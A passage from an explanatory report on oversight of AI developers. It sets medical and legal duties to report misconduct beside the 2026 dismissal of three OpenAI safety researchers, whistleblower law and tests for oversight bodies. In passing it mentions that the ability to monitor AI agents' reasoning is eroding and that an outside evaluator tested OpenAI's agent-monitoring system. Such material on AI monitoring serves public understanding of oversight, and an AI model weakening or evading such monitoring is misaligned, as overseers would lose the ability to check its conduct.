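At Bristol, Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist at the hospital, collected figures on the babies' deaths and raised the alarm. He had no official role as an inspector and little protection. He left for a job in Australia in 1996.

Medicine has since made reporting a duty. The GMC's *Good Medical Practice*, first published in 1995, told doctors to protect patients from colleagues whose conduct, performance or health they believed was a threat. In 1998 Parliament passed the Public Interest Disclosure Act, which allows workers to claim compensation if their employer punishes them for reporting wrongdoing. The duty also applies to managers who are doctors. The GMC struck off John Roylance, the Bristol hospital trust's chief executive, for failing to act on the warnings, even though he did not treat the children.

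American lawyers in most states must report serious misconduct by other lawyers. In 1988 the Illinois Supreme Court suspended a lawyer, James Himmel, for a year because he had not reported another lawyer who stole a client's money. Reports by Illinois lawyers then rose sharply. A duty to report can work when a court enforces it, and it lets lawyers who report tell angry colleagues that they had no choice.

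Such rules do not guarantee that anyone will listen. The GMC's guidance was in force when Ian Paterson's colleagues raised their concerns, but he kept operating for years.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

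KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, gives the researchers' account. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

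Korbak said OpenAI told him, without details and not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for spending months warning that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think.

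OpenAI replied that an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. In the same statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that their mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

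Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published the evidence. A company that builds powerful AI has good reason to punish leaks, since a thief could misuse its secrets, and employers often keep the details of dismissals private. Wang's account also fits OpenAI's claim that the case involved more than METR. But OpenAI's wording suggests that the researchers' work with an outside evaluator was part of the case against them, which is roughly what Korbak and Balesni say.

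The dismissals can discourage other staff whichever account is true. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid their personal phones would be searched for messages to him or to outside groups, according to Formosa Deportiva. He had also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to cut its ties with METR, but it did not. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, and the agreement of 16 November followed. But an evaluator inside a company still relies on staff to tell it where to look, and OpenAI's staff do not know exactly what their three colleagues did wrong.

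### What the law protects

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had required departing staff to agree never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act now protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for raising concerns with the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide a way to report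 anonymously inside the company. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove it would have dismissed them anyway.

These protections seem to fit the OpenAI case badly. Korbak's internal warnings might be protected if he could tie them to a catastrophic risk. But METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company, and the Act does not appear to protect an employee for talking to such an evaluator, even one the company has invited in. A legislature could fill this gap by protecting staff who report to approved evaluators. Companies would reasonably ask for limits on disclosing trade secrets.

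Whistleblower protection is uneven elsewhere. The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower rules to breaches of the Act, and the European AI Office has run a channel for confidential reports since November 2025. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 that would apply nationwide. The GMC's guidance requires doctors to report dangers, but none of these measures requires AI engineers to do so.

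### Four tests for an oversight body

Anyone can put these questions to a body that claims to oversee AI developers:

- Who appoints its members, and who can remove them? The GMC's members do not owe their seats to doctors' votes. Each company that signed the Accord chooses its own auditor.
- Who pays, and could they stop paying after a bad report? Free computing and access count as payment. METR refuses the companies' money but uses their models.
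- Who may see what? A strong body can demand a document that the company has not offered, and staff can talk to it without their employer finding out. METR's access at Anthropic is the widest so far, but Anthropic can end it.
- Who may publish? The company should not be able to block a finding because it is embarrassing, and readers should be able to tell when something is missing. METR's terms at Anthropic pass this test and SecureBio's do not.
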